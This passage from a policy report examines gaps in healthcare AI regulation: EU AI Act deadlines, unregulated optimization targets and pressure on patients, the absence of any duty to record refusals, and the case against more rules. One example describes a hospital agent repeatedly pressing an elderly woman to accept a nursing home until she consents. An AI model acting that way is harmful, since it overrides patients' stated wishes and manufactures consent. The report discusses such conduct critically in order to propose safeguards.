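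A patient may also ask for an explanation of an important decision based on an emergency triage tool, but this right does not cover systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices. A tool that only helps a hospital manage its beds may not count as high-risk.

As passed in 2024, the Act set these duties to begin in August 2026 for uses such as triage and in August 2027 for medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest. The next month it proposed exempting medical devices from most of the Act's direct requirements. A hospital that buys a high-risk system should have the supplier state in writing which duties the supplier currently meets.

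### Conflicts that no rule covers

The largest gap is in the rules on what the software is optimized for. A US hospital may legally optimize its discharge software for fewer readmissions and ignore deaths, as long as the result does not discriminate. Medicare's discharge rules require the hospital to consider the patient's goals, but not to measure how often the software worked against those goals.

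Pressure to accept care is also largely unregulated. The rules on denials protect patients who want treatment that an insurer won't pay for, but the 84-year-old woman is being pressed to accept care she doesn't want. If a hospital's agent contacts her four times about a nursing home, it hasn't denied her anything, and if she finally agrees, the record will show consent. The same is true of a nursing-home resident whose insurer raises a do-not-resuscitate order every quarter until she signs.

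These laws also do not require operators to count refusals or record what happened after them. Regulators who investigate a complaint may find complete records of the software's accuracy but no record of how often it acted against a patient's wishes.

### The case against more regulation

Complying with rules costs money, and some rules produce paperwork that nobody uses. The health department expects October's changes to its certification programme to save $1.5 billion in compliance costs. When it proposed dropping the model cards, it said their clinical usefulness had not been demonstrated, according to Reed Smith. This objection is serious, because a busy hospital may file 31 facts about each of a hundred tools without reading them. Differences between state laws add legal costs, which small developers can least afford.

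Strict rules can also protect bad human decisions. Yaver (2026), a critic of WISeR, acknowledges in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* the argument for it, that traditional Medicare gives doctors a reason to order too many services by paying them for each one. *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that officials said advance approval can reduce fraud and contain costs. A law that makes an unnecessary injection harder to question does not benefit the patient who receives it. Existing law also covers the worst cases, since a patient can sue if she is given treatment she refused.

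These objections are stronger against long disclosure lists and blanket bans on software than against a short rule that an operator must record refusals, block the refused action and report how often the block failed. A hospital needs those records to run the system properly anyway, so the extra cost would be small, and a regulator could check compliance by phoning a few dozen patients. But lawmakers would have to define a refusal precisely enough for software to record it. With a poor definition, hospitals might count only refusals on an official form, and a patient who simply said no would lose protection.
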